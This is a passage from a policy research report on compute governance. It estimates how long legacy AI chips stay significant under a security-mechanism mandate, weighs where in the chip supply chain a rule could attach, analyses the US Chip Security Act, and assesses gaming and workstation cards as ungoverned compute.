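The figure of 2.5 is for growth in compute sold each quarter, but the model requires growth in total compute. The two rates converge if sales keep growing at a steady rate, and they are currently close, since Li puts growth in total compute over the past year at 2.6-fold.

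Each year of delay multiplies the stock of legacy chips by 2.5 but doesn't change how fast their share falls after the mandate takes effect. Their share is 6.4% three years later whether the mandate starts in 2027 or 2030, so a government that watches only the share would see no harm in waiting.

| Mandate takes effect at the start of | Legacy stock (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 million |
| 2028 | 125 million |
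| 2029 | 310 million |
| 2030 | 780 million |

The first row is already unrealistic. If secure mechanisms take 18 months to four years to develop, as an estimate cited by Ansari suggests, a mandate could start between mid-2028 and the beginning of 2031. The legacy stock would be about 200 million H100e at the earlier date and nearly 2 billion at the later one. A weaker mechanism that is ready sooner, such as a location check, could be more useful than a better one that arrives years later, at least if engineers can strengthen it afterwards. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain more likely to loosen, which would make the extra chips more numerous and harder to find.

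But growth of 2.5-fold a year may not last. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI accelerators. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity.

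*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that the new forecast puts spending at $627 billion in 2027 and $796 billion in 2029, or growth of about 13% a year. If each dollar also buys about 30% more compute every year, the historical rate Epoch AI estimates, the amount of compute added would grow about 1.5-fold each year. The true figure could be higher, because SemiAnalysis expects prices to fall more than volumes.

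The next table starts from a legacy stock of 50 million H100e, of which makers sold 30 million in the last year before the mandate.

| Yearly growth in new compute | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 1.5× | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| No growth | 63% | 45% | 36% |

If growth is slower, old chips stay important for longer, but delaying a mandate does less harm. At 1.5-fold growth, a mandate at the start of 2031 would leave about 420 million H100e of legacy chips instead of 2 billion.

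The assumption that every new chip is governed matters even more. If 5% of new compute were ungoverned, because of makers outside the regime or exemptions within it, the new ungoverned chips would total 37 million H100e after three years at 2.5-fold growth. They would overtake the 50 million legacy chips a few months later. The ungoverned share would then settle near 5% instead of falling towards zero.

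The projection also depends on whether the years are counted from when governed chips first go on sale or from when ungoverned ones stop being sold. Older data from Epoch AI on Nvidia alone suggest that a generation of chips falls below half of cumulative compute about four years after its launch. That is slower than in the model, partly because Nvidia keeps selling a design long after launch. A rule that applied only to new designs, and let makers keep selling existing ones, would therefore take years longer to work than the model implies.

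### How long old chips stay in use

The typical life of three to six years is a rough estimate, and Epoch AI calls exact figures controversial. Public data on failure rates are sparse, so a range is safer than a single number. The table assumes that every chip works until a fixed age and then stops, and that a mandate takes effect once makers have sold 50 million H100e.

| Years after the mandate | Legacy chips left, six-year life | Legacy chips left, three-year life |
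|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 47 million |
| 1 | 49 million | 42 million |
| 2 | 49 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 47 million | 0 |
| 4 | 42 million | 0 |
| 5 | 30 million | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Retirement removes little compute at first because the stock is young. Compute has grown 2.5-fold a year, so 60% of it is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. Most legacy chips therefore retire at about the same time, near the end of the period. Real chips would fail more gradually. If a tenth of them failed each year, 36 million H100e would be left after three years. That reduction is useful, but bringing the mandate forward by six months would have a larger effect.

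Owners usually retire chips for economic reasons before they break, and those reasons currently favour keeping them. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of cooling and other equipment. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,200 a year, while the chip costs around $25,000 to buy. Once the owner has paid for the chip, it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

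Few owners will scrap a working H100 while demand for computing power grows much faster than supply. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

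A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect. If a site cannot get more power, its owner can raise output only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Based on the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, an H100 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per watt as its predecessor, the A100, and Google's TPU v6e about 2.8 times as many as the v5e. Delays in connecting new data centres to the grid could therefore lead owners to remove old chips from the best sites quite quickly.

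Those chips would not necessarily stop working, though. A buyer with spare electricity elsewhere could run them, and someone running a secret project would care less about efficiency than about having chips that no regulator can see. For a regime, a chip is retired only when it has been destroyed or has failed beyond repair. The six-year column is safer for planning, and a cautious inspector would allow for some chips lasting longer.

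### Share of the total or amount left over

The optimistic view is that new chips soon provide far more compute than legacy ones, so a regime can concentrate on new production. Growth over the past few years supports this. The chips in Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If a mandate had begun in January 2024, these chips would have been the legacy stock, and two years later they would have made up only about 8% of the world's compute. The true share would have been slightly higher, since the data for those years omit Amazon, AMD and Huawei. About a million of the chips were A100s or the version of the A100 made for China, and these would have made up less than 2% of the world's compute by then.

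The same history also supports Scher and colleagues' objection that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Nvidia's later sales did not slow those 1.6 million H100e, which could still do about ten training runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

The table below tests both arguments on a mandate that leaves 50 million H100e of legacy chips. The third column uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, which 290,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach. The last two columns use a moving frontier. Extending Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in training compute from Grok 4 gives a frontier run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, which would need about 1.45 million H100s for 100 days. The table ignores retirement and assumes that one owner could pool every legacy chip, so it shows the most the old stock could do.

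| Years after the mandate | Legacy share | Simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | Frontier runs, if the frontier grows 5× a year | Frontier runs, if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 170 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 | 40% | 170 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 16% | 170 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 170 | 0.3 | 2 |

Scher and colleagues are right if the threshold is fixed. The old chips' share falls by more than 90% in three years, but the number of forbidden runs they could perform stays the same. With a six-year chip life, that number would fall only from about 170 to 160. Only a three-year life would solve the problem in that time, and a regime cannot count on chips failing that soon. Better algorithms make the problem worse.

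The optimists have the better case when legacy chips are compared with a growing frontier. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold, all the legacy chips in the world could not match one of them after three years. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest site three years after a mandate would be about 35 times larger than the largest at the start, and an ungoverned site that could not add chips would be far behind it.

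However, frontier runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long when total compute grows only 2.5-fold. A frontier run would take up 3% of the world's compute at the start of the table and 23% three years later. Epoch AI describes the same limit for companies, noting that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years and could then grow only as fast as the industry. The last column is therefore the more cautious guide. In that column, the legacy stock could still match two frontier runs after three years, but only if someone gathered nearly all of it.

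Which test matters depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. If a government wants to see frontier training or stay ahead of a rival, old chips lose importance quickly, and the coverage share is a fair measure of progress. If it fears a model that can help make a pathogen, old chips could still produce that model, even if governed data centres hold much larger models that might help with defence.

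A ban on training larger models would also weaken the optimistic case, which assumes that AI companies keep buying enough new chips to swamp the old ones. They buy these chips partly for such training, so a ban would probably reduce orders, even if companies kept buying chips to run existing models. If additions held steady rather than falling, legacy chips would still make up 36% of the total after three years. The frontier would also stop moving, so the old chips would no longer fall behind it.

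The pooling assumption exaggerates the threat, since nobody could secretly assemble 50 million H100e, and five well-known companies own most of them. But a hidden project would need far fewer. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 0.6% of a legacy stock of 50 million. If the mandate came a year later, that share would fall to 0.23%, and after two years to 0.09%. Each year of delay therefore more than halves the share of old chips that inspectors could miss without leaving enough for such a run.

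## Binding every maker of new AI chips

A mandate stops the stock of ungoverned chips from growing only if it binds nearly everyone who designs AI accelerators. Few companies do. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators but produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Start-ups such as Cerebras and smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon supply most of the rest.

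### Who supplies the compute

These companies do not publish their shares of world compute, but the figures in the previous section give a rough estimate of two-thirds for Nvidia. Jensen Huang's count of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips comes to about 11.5 million H100e, if one Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s. The world had perhaps 16 million H100e at that point, so Nvidia's share was around 70%. Subtracting Google's 5 million H100e and about a million each for Amazon's and Huawei's chips from the 20 million at the end of 2025 leaves 13 million, or 65%. That remainder includes AMD's chips but leaves out the Nvidia chips that Google owns.

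Third-quarter shipments provide a more recent check on Google's share. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs that quarter. If all makers together add 33 million H100e this year and growth is steady, they added about 9 million in the quarter, so the TPUs were a little over a fifth of the total.

| Designer | Approximate share of AI compute | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Two-thirds | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments |
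| Google | A fifth to a quarter | Google and its cloud customers |
| Amazon | At least 4% | Amazon and its cloud customers, chiefly Anthropic |
| Huawei | About 6% of chips in 2025 | Chinese companies |
| AMD, Microsoft, Meta, Cambricon, start-ups | A few per cent together | Mixed |

A rule that bound only Nvidia would therefore leave about a third of new compute ungoverned. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, makers will add about 80 million H100e in 2027, including about 27 million from other designers. That is more than half the size of today's legacy stock, and enough for about 90 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The rule would also miss much of the training at two of the five leading American developers, because Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and Amazon built its largest Trainium sites for Anthropic.

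### Chips that a company builds for itself

Google and Broadcom design a TPU for a Google data centre in Iowa. TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, a contractor assembles it into a server, and Google installs it. A rule on sales would not apply because there is no sale, and an export rule would not apply because the chip enters the United States and never leaves. If Google sent the same chip to its data centre in Finland, an export rule could apply even without a sale.

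The simplest fix is to change what triggers the duty. A law could forbid anyone to manufacture or put into service an accelerator above a certain performance level unless it has a working mechanism. It would apply equally to Google and Nvidia.

Technically, in-house chips should be among the easiest to govern. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. But a regulator would find Google's reports harder to trust. When Nvidia sells a chip to Microsoft, Nvidia can check a report that Microsoft has an interest in falsifying. Google designs its own chips, writes their firmware, runs the data center and holds the cryptographic keys, so an outside body would need independent evidence, such as a count from the factory or a key that Google does not control.

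### Where in the supply chain a rule could attach

Lawmakers could place a duty on the designer or on any of the firms that later handle the chip. The choice affects how many companies they must supervise and which chips the duty fails to cover.

| Point in the chain | Firms to bind | Whose law reaches them | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Four for over 90% of compute | United States | Chinese designers, new entrants |
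| Foundry (makes the processor) | TSMC for nearly every leading design outside China | Taiwan, and the US through export law | Chinese foundries, orders through front companies |
| Packaging (joins processor and memory) | TSMC and a few contractors | Mainly Taiwan, and the US through export law | Packaging inside China |
| HBM supplier | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the US | Accelerators that use other kinds of memory |
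| Server maker | Dozens | Taiwan, the US, China and others | Loose boards, small assemblers |
| Cloud operator | Five for about 70% of compute, hundreds for the rest | The US for the largest, local law for many others | Private owners who rent to nobody |

The main duty should fall on the chip's designer, because only the designer can build a mechanism into the chip and sign the firmware that runs on it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American companies, so a single US statute could bind the designers of more than nine-tenths of the world's compute without a treaty. No such statute is close to passing. The bills before Congress rely on export law, which does not cover chips in American data centres.

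Designers can also impose conditions further down the supply chain. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, who their customers are and how much capacity each needs. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre runs late. It has not published these terms. A seller with more orders than chips can set conditions that a legislature might take years to agree on, but it would lose much of this leverage once supply caught up with demand.

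Foundries are a good second check. A foundry receives a chip's layout but does not write its firmware, so it cannot tell whether a mechanism will work, but it can refuse to manufacture a design that lacks a certificate. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading design outside China. US export rules apply to TSMC because they can cover foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule along these lines, telling foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had specific grounds to think otherwise, such as an approved designer or a trusted packager's statement that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.) The weak point is that a foundry may not know who is really ordering, which is how Huawei was allegedly able to buy from TSMC through front companies.

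Packagers and memory suppliers are more useful for counting chips than for governing them. The packager handles every finished accelerator and could record a serial number for each. The supply of HBM also limits how many chips China can make, and HBM sales offer an independent check on the packager's record. An H100 carries five stacks, so a million H100s need five million. If the memory makers had delivered six million, an inspector would want to trace the other million. Some accelerators, such as those of Cerebras, keep their working memory on the processor and use no HBM, but these are a small part of the market.

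Server makers are poorly suited to carry the main duty, because there are many of them in several countries and a determined buyer can assemble a server from boards. Cloud operators are more promising, because a rule on them can cover chips already in use. The United States has begun to regulate them for a narrower purpose. According to Faisal, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

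A chip's points are its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the rates used earlier in this report, that many chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year. The limit would stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster in one place but would still let it train models that the strictest treaty proposal would ban. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same rule requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

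Rules at several of these points would reinforce one another. If designers had to build in the mechanism, foundries had to refuse uncertified designs, and packagers and memory makers had to report their volumes, a company trying to make ungoverned accelerators at scale would need accomplices in at least three industries, or a separate supply chain like Huawei's.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

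The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to a mandate on every maker of new AI chips, but it is much narrower. Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. The most detailed recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, filed for the House defence bill on 28 June.

It covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under existing export-control categories, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It exempts products neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would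 have to allow reliable checks on whether the product has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names.

Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the US, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce trusts;
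- location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce judges able to show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could vary the required mechanisms by region and company. Amazon and Google could probably comply at their foreign data centres with statements, if they showed that they kept secure control of the chips until disposal. Location checks would then apply mostly to foreign buyers.

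The next table gives the deadlines, with dates that assume the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule and basic requirement | December 2027 |
| 2 years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, then one a year for three years | December 2028 |
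| Up to 4 years | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms that the first assessment identifies | December 2030 |

These dates have slipped since lawmakers introduced the bill. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version required basic mechanisms within 180 days and the assessment within a year, and that Commerce "shall" require stronger mechanisms under that version but "may" under the current text. Under the March committee text, the final rule had to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but the June amendment changed this to "may include". Rehman also objects that the audits need only be periodic. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can bring chips back before it, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

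The law would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It places no duty on a foundry unless the foundry also designs the chip, so it lacks the second line of defence described above. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they hurt American competitiveness and national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. Huizenga's text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

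#### How much compute it would touch

The June text, like the March one, exempts chips in the United States. Based on the customs-based shares in the previous section, countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If China's share stayed the same, they received about 12% in the first half of 2026. The act would therefore cover between 12% and 18% of new compute, plus any American chips the government licenses for China.

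The share of all compute that the act covers would grow slowly. If the requirement starts in December 2027 and compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in 2028 will make up 60% of the total at the end of that year, so the act would cover 7% to 11%. After three years it would cover 11% to 17%, and it could never pass 18% unless where the chips go changed. The act also applies to transfers within a foreign country, which would raise these numbers a little. For example, an old H100 in Malaysia could come under the act when its owner sold it to another Malaysian company.

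Even these figures are too high, because a chip that complies through an audit carries no mechanism of its own and so is not governed in the sense used here. The act's coverage is reasonable for catching illegal exports. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants any chip that leaves the country to carry a tag, Faisal reports. But the act would not affect the largest known training sites, so it cannot be the basis for a limit on training.

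#### Whether it will pass

The act now looks likely to become law. In July, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that the Senate was set to add the act and two other bills to its version of the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of disrupting global supply chains. House and Senate leaders later agreed to the plan, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed.

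Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the defence money (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. That seems a little low now that Scott has agreed, though negotiators could still weaken the text.

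### Whether the requirement is feasible

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the bill's requirements may be infeasible. Trade associations have also argued that the technology should be validated at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for AI safety, calls this a catch-22, because companies will not deploy location checks worldwide until a law makes them. It adds that chips already stream data on temperature and power use to their owners, that software could add location to that data, and that Nvidia itself has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop".

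In a November interview with MIT Technology Review, Bill Foster gave a contrary account of what Nvidia had said in private. According to Newsroom America's summary, the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not already doing it, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is weak evidence on its own, because the remark was unrecorded and he is a sponsor of the bill.

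Nvidia's later conduct supports it. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, to verify where its products are and who has them, but it gave no start date. According to Martin, the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is under 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in Huang's count, but far more than a laboratory demonstration. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from anywhere in China, but checks could fail near a border.

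The industry's objection is hard to defend against the bill as written, because a company could comply by sending auditors to count its servers, and nobody thinks that is infeasible. The objection is stronger against a mechanism that must resist an owner with time, money and physical access to the chip. The act does not initially require such a mechanism. Cost is also a fair concern. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers there already face new compliance work, although the reseller would gladly install Nvidia's tool if it helped to get chips approved.

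Commerce may be able to act before the bill becomes law. While it was pending, Cotton and Huizenga, its Senate and House sponsors, wrote to ask the government to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. His bill would be the first of these American proposals to limit a chip's use as well as report its location.

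### From a mandate to new silicon

A software requirement can take effect within a year because the chips already exist. A requirement for new hardware takes much longer, because a new chip typically takes three years to go from first plans to large shipments. Engineers first settle the architecture, then spend a year or more on detailed design and testing before they send the final layout to the foundry. Making the wafers takes several months, and packaging and testing take more. If the first chips have a fault, the designer must correct the layout and have another batch made. In 2024, Nvidia had to alter Blackwell's manufacturing masks to raise the share of working chips, which delayed production by some months.

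Designers also work on several generations at once. In March 2025 Nvidia announced chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028. By now its engineers must have finished most of the 2027 design and made the main decisions about the 2028 design. A law passed this month requiring a new security module on the processor would probably first affect chips sold in 2029 or 2030. By the earlier projection, that would leave at least 310 million H100e of legacy chips, compared with 125 million if an acceptable firmware mechanism came into force at the start of 2028.

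A sensible mandate would therefore begin by requiring firmware checks on all AI chips now on sale, using the cryptographic keys that recent Nvidia chips already contain, and would add tamper-resistant hardware when new designs were ready. A separate module on the server board might serve until then, since boards are quicker to redesign than processors, but they are also easier for an owner to remove or replace.

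The hardware stage needs a date after which nobody may sell chips without the security module. If the rule applied only to designs begun after a certain day, designers who expected it might hurry to finish one more generation without the module. A last-sale date gives them a reason to add it early. But a module designed in a rush could have flaws that no update can fix, making it a poor basis for a treaty. Ansari's estimate that secure mechanisms take 18 months to four years to develop suggests setting the date about four years ahead and starting the design work now.

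### Signs that a mandate is failing

Any performance threshold encourages chipmakers to design chips that fall just below it. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, restricted fast chips that could exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government tightened the rules and set one of the new thresholds at 2,400 points of processing performance, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

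It takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in arithmetic, but the H20 has more memory and moves data to and from it faster, so it runs finished models well. A regulator who saw only the scores would have missed much of its value. If makers were designing chips to avoid the threshold, a plot of every new chip's score would show a cluster just below the line and few just above it. The act's phrase about functionally equivalent items gives Commerce some power to respond. However, the act exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres, so makers could still avoid the rules by changing how they label and advertise a chip.

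Vendor shares would reveal a different failure, the growth of designers outside the rule. If their share of new compute rose from 5% to 10% over a year, the ungoverned stock would be growing faster than total compute, however well the controls on governed chips worked. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates are probably precise enough to show a change of that size in a large designer such as Google. They would be slower to show a new entrant, because small makers publish so little. Orders for HBM and advanced packaging would give an earlier warning, since a company planning to sell a million accelerators has to book both well in advance.

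A surge in orders for chips without the mechanism in the months before the deadline would also mean that buyers were stocking up. Regulators could see this in customs data but could do little about it unless the rule applied from the date of delivery, with no exemption for orders already placed.

Once the mechanisms were in use, the most direct measure would be the fraction of exported chips that responded to their latest check. To calculate it, Commerce would need the record of chips and users, as well as the reports of failed checks, both of which the June text makes optional. Without both, officials could know how many chips had left the factory with a mechanism but not how many still had a working one.

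## Deciding what to do about gaming graphics cards

The Chip Security Act exempts gaming cards, which is the right decision for nearly all their owners. But a buyer with thousands of these cards has a cheap AI cluster with no governance mechanism in it, and Chinese technology companies now buy gaming and workstation cards on that scale.

### How a gaming card differs from a data-centre chip

Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, belongs to the same Blackwell generation as its B300 data-centre chip. The B300 figures below are approximate, and the chip's price varies between buyers.

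| | RTX 5090 | B300 | B300 ÷ RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 838 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 5 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, as normally used in training | 210 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 11 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB per second | 8 TB per second | 4.5 |
| Link to other chips | 128 GB per second | 1,800 GB per second | 14 |
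| Power | 575 watts | Up to 1,400 watts | 2.4 |
| Price | $2,000 at launch | $40,000 or more | 20 or more |

At the launch price, $40,000 would buy twenty RTX 5090s, though shops often charge more. Together they could do nearly four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one B300 and almost twice as much training arithmetic, but they would use eight times as much electricity.

An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e by the usual definition, but this overstates its performance in training, which normally multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits. Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed for this arithmetic, so an RTX 5090 is equivalent to only 0.21 of an H100 when doing it.

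Memory and links matter even more for large training runs. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight itself, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1,600 gigabytes, which takes six B300s or fifty RTX 5090s. The six B300s fit in one server and exchange data over Nvidia's fast links. The fifty gaming cards fill six or seven machines. The network between machines is usually much slower than the links inside them, so the cards spend much of their time waiting for one another's results.

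Running a finished model is much less demanding. An operator can give each card a few of the model's layers and pass the intermediate result from card to card. In a large model, that result might be 7,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 14 kilobytes per token, which even a slow link carries almost instantly. The main limit on speed is how fast each card can read its own memory, and the gaming card reads more memory per second for each dollar than the B300 does. A company serving millions of users would still want fast links to use each chip more fully, but a small group running one model can do without them.

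### How much compute the world's gaming cards hold

Quarterly counts by Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, add up to roughly 200 million desktop graphics cards shipped from 2021 to 2025. Most were mid-range models. An RTX 4060 performs about 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an RTX 5070 about 250 trillion, while many older cards manage less than either. If the average is 150 trillion, the total is:

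200 million × 150 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion (one H100) ≈ 15 million H100e

If the cards average 100 or 200 trillion operations per second, they would total 10 or 20 million H100e. Gaming cards therefore have perhaps 30% as much compute as the world's dedicated AI chips, which total 50 million H100e, or about 15% as much for the arithmetic used in training. The estimate leaves out gaming laptops and consoles and assumes all the cards still work.

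Gaming graphics cards belong to well over 100 million people, so nobody could gather more than a small share of them. Only the fastest are worth gathering. If 2% of the 200 million cards are RTX 4090s and 5090s, which is a guess, there are 4 million of these, totalling about 1.5 million H100e.

The next table shows how many RTX 5090s a 100-day training run would take. It assumes 20% utilisation, half the rate assumed earlier for H100s, to allow for the slow links. The costs use the launch price and exclude the computers that hold the cards.

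| Size of training run | RTX 5090s | Cost of the cards | Power for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 | $5.5 million | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28,000 | $55 million | 16 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 280,000 | $550 million | 160 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 million | $5.5 billion | 1,600 megawatts |

The obstacles to building a training cluster from gaming cards are supply and electricity, not money, since the cards cost less than the H100s needed for the same run. Before mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended in September 2022, single companies ran tens of thousands of graphics cards, so a cluster large enough for 10²⁵ FLOP is realistic. A training cluster would be harder to build, though, because its cards must exchange far more data than miners' cards did.

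Chinese companies have made the largest recent purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cites a Financial Times report that the country's technology companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards for AI. At 0.3 to 0.4 H100e each, a million cards would equal 300,000 to 400,000 H100e. A company with a quarter of them would have slightly too few for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, even if it could put them all on one site. For now, 10²⁶ FLOP looks like about the largest training run anyone could do on such cards, and only a very large company with a friendly government could manage it.

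### What the export rules allow

US export rules began to cover the fastest gaming cards in November 2023, using the points score described in the previous section. Restrictions on data-centre chips can start at 1,600 points, but the rule exempted cards neither designed nor marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. For cards above that threshold, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department, which could then demand a licence. An RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 and an RTX 5090 about 6,700. In practice, cards as fast as the RTX 4090 have been barred from China since November 2023, according to 快科技's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026).

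Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the RTX 4090D and then the RTX 5090D, which both scored just under 4,800. Press reports since late 2023 have also described Chinese workshops refitting high-end gaming cards for use in servers. There is no reliable count of the refitted cards, and the million cards in the Financial Times report include both gaming and workstation models.

Workstation cards, which are graphics cards for professional computers, now matter more than gaming cards. They often use the same processors as gaming cards but have more memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 at about $11,400 each, as Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October. The card complies with the export rules, so it presumably scores below 4,800, which makes it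 at most 0.3 H100e. The buyers are therefore paying at least $38,000 per H100e, well above the roughly $25,000 that an H100 costs, so they must be very short of better chips.

China's big technology companies want the cards mainly for running models, and commercial shipments are due to start in early 2027, according to 권 (2026), *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. But early tests by ByteDance and others found that large numbers of linked cards could also do the main training of small models, according to a report in The Information cited by 정 (2026), *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*. According to the same report, more than 10 million cards are on order in China, and Nvidia plans to make 6 million over one to two years.

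If all 6 million cards went to China, they would provide 1.8 million H100e, nearly as much compute as the country had at the end of 2025. Deliveries will probably be far smaller. One Reuters source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they requested, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the share at about 1%. With roughly 6 million cards on order in October, that would mean 60,000 to 600,000 cards, or at most 20,000 to 180,000 H100e. Nvidia's production plans limit this number more than any rule does.

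The exemption for products "not designed or marketed" for data centres therefore already works poorly. A workstation card can have twice the computing power of Nvidia's H20 data-centre chip and still qualify, even if the maker knows that cloud companies are ordering hundreds of thousands of them. The Chip Security Act has a similar exemption, so these cards would probably also lack a security mechanism.

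Nvidia's own licence is stricter on paper. Since late 2017, the terms for its GeForce gaming driver have forbidden use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop smaller-scale use by researchers. No technical lock enforces this contractual ban, and several rental services openly offer GeForce cards by the hour. The terms do not apply to workstation cards. The licence gives Nvidia a reason to refuse support to a large buyer, but a regulator could not rely on it.

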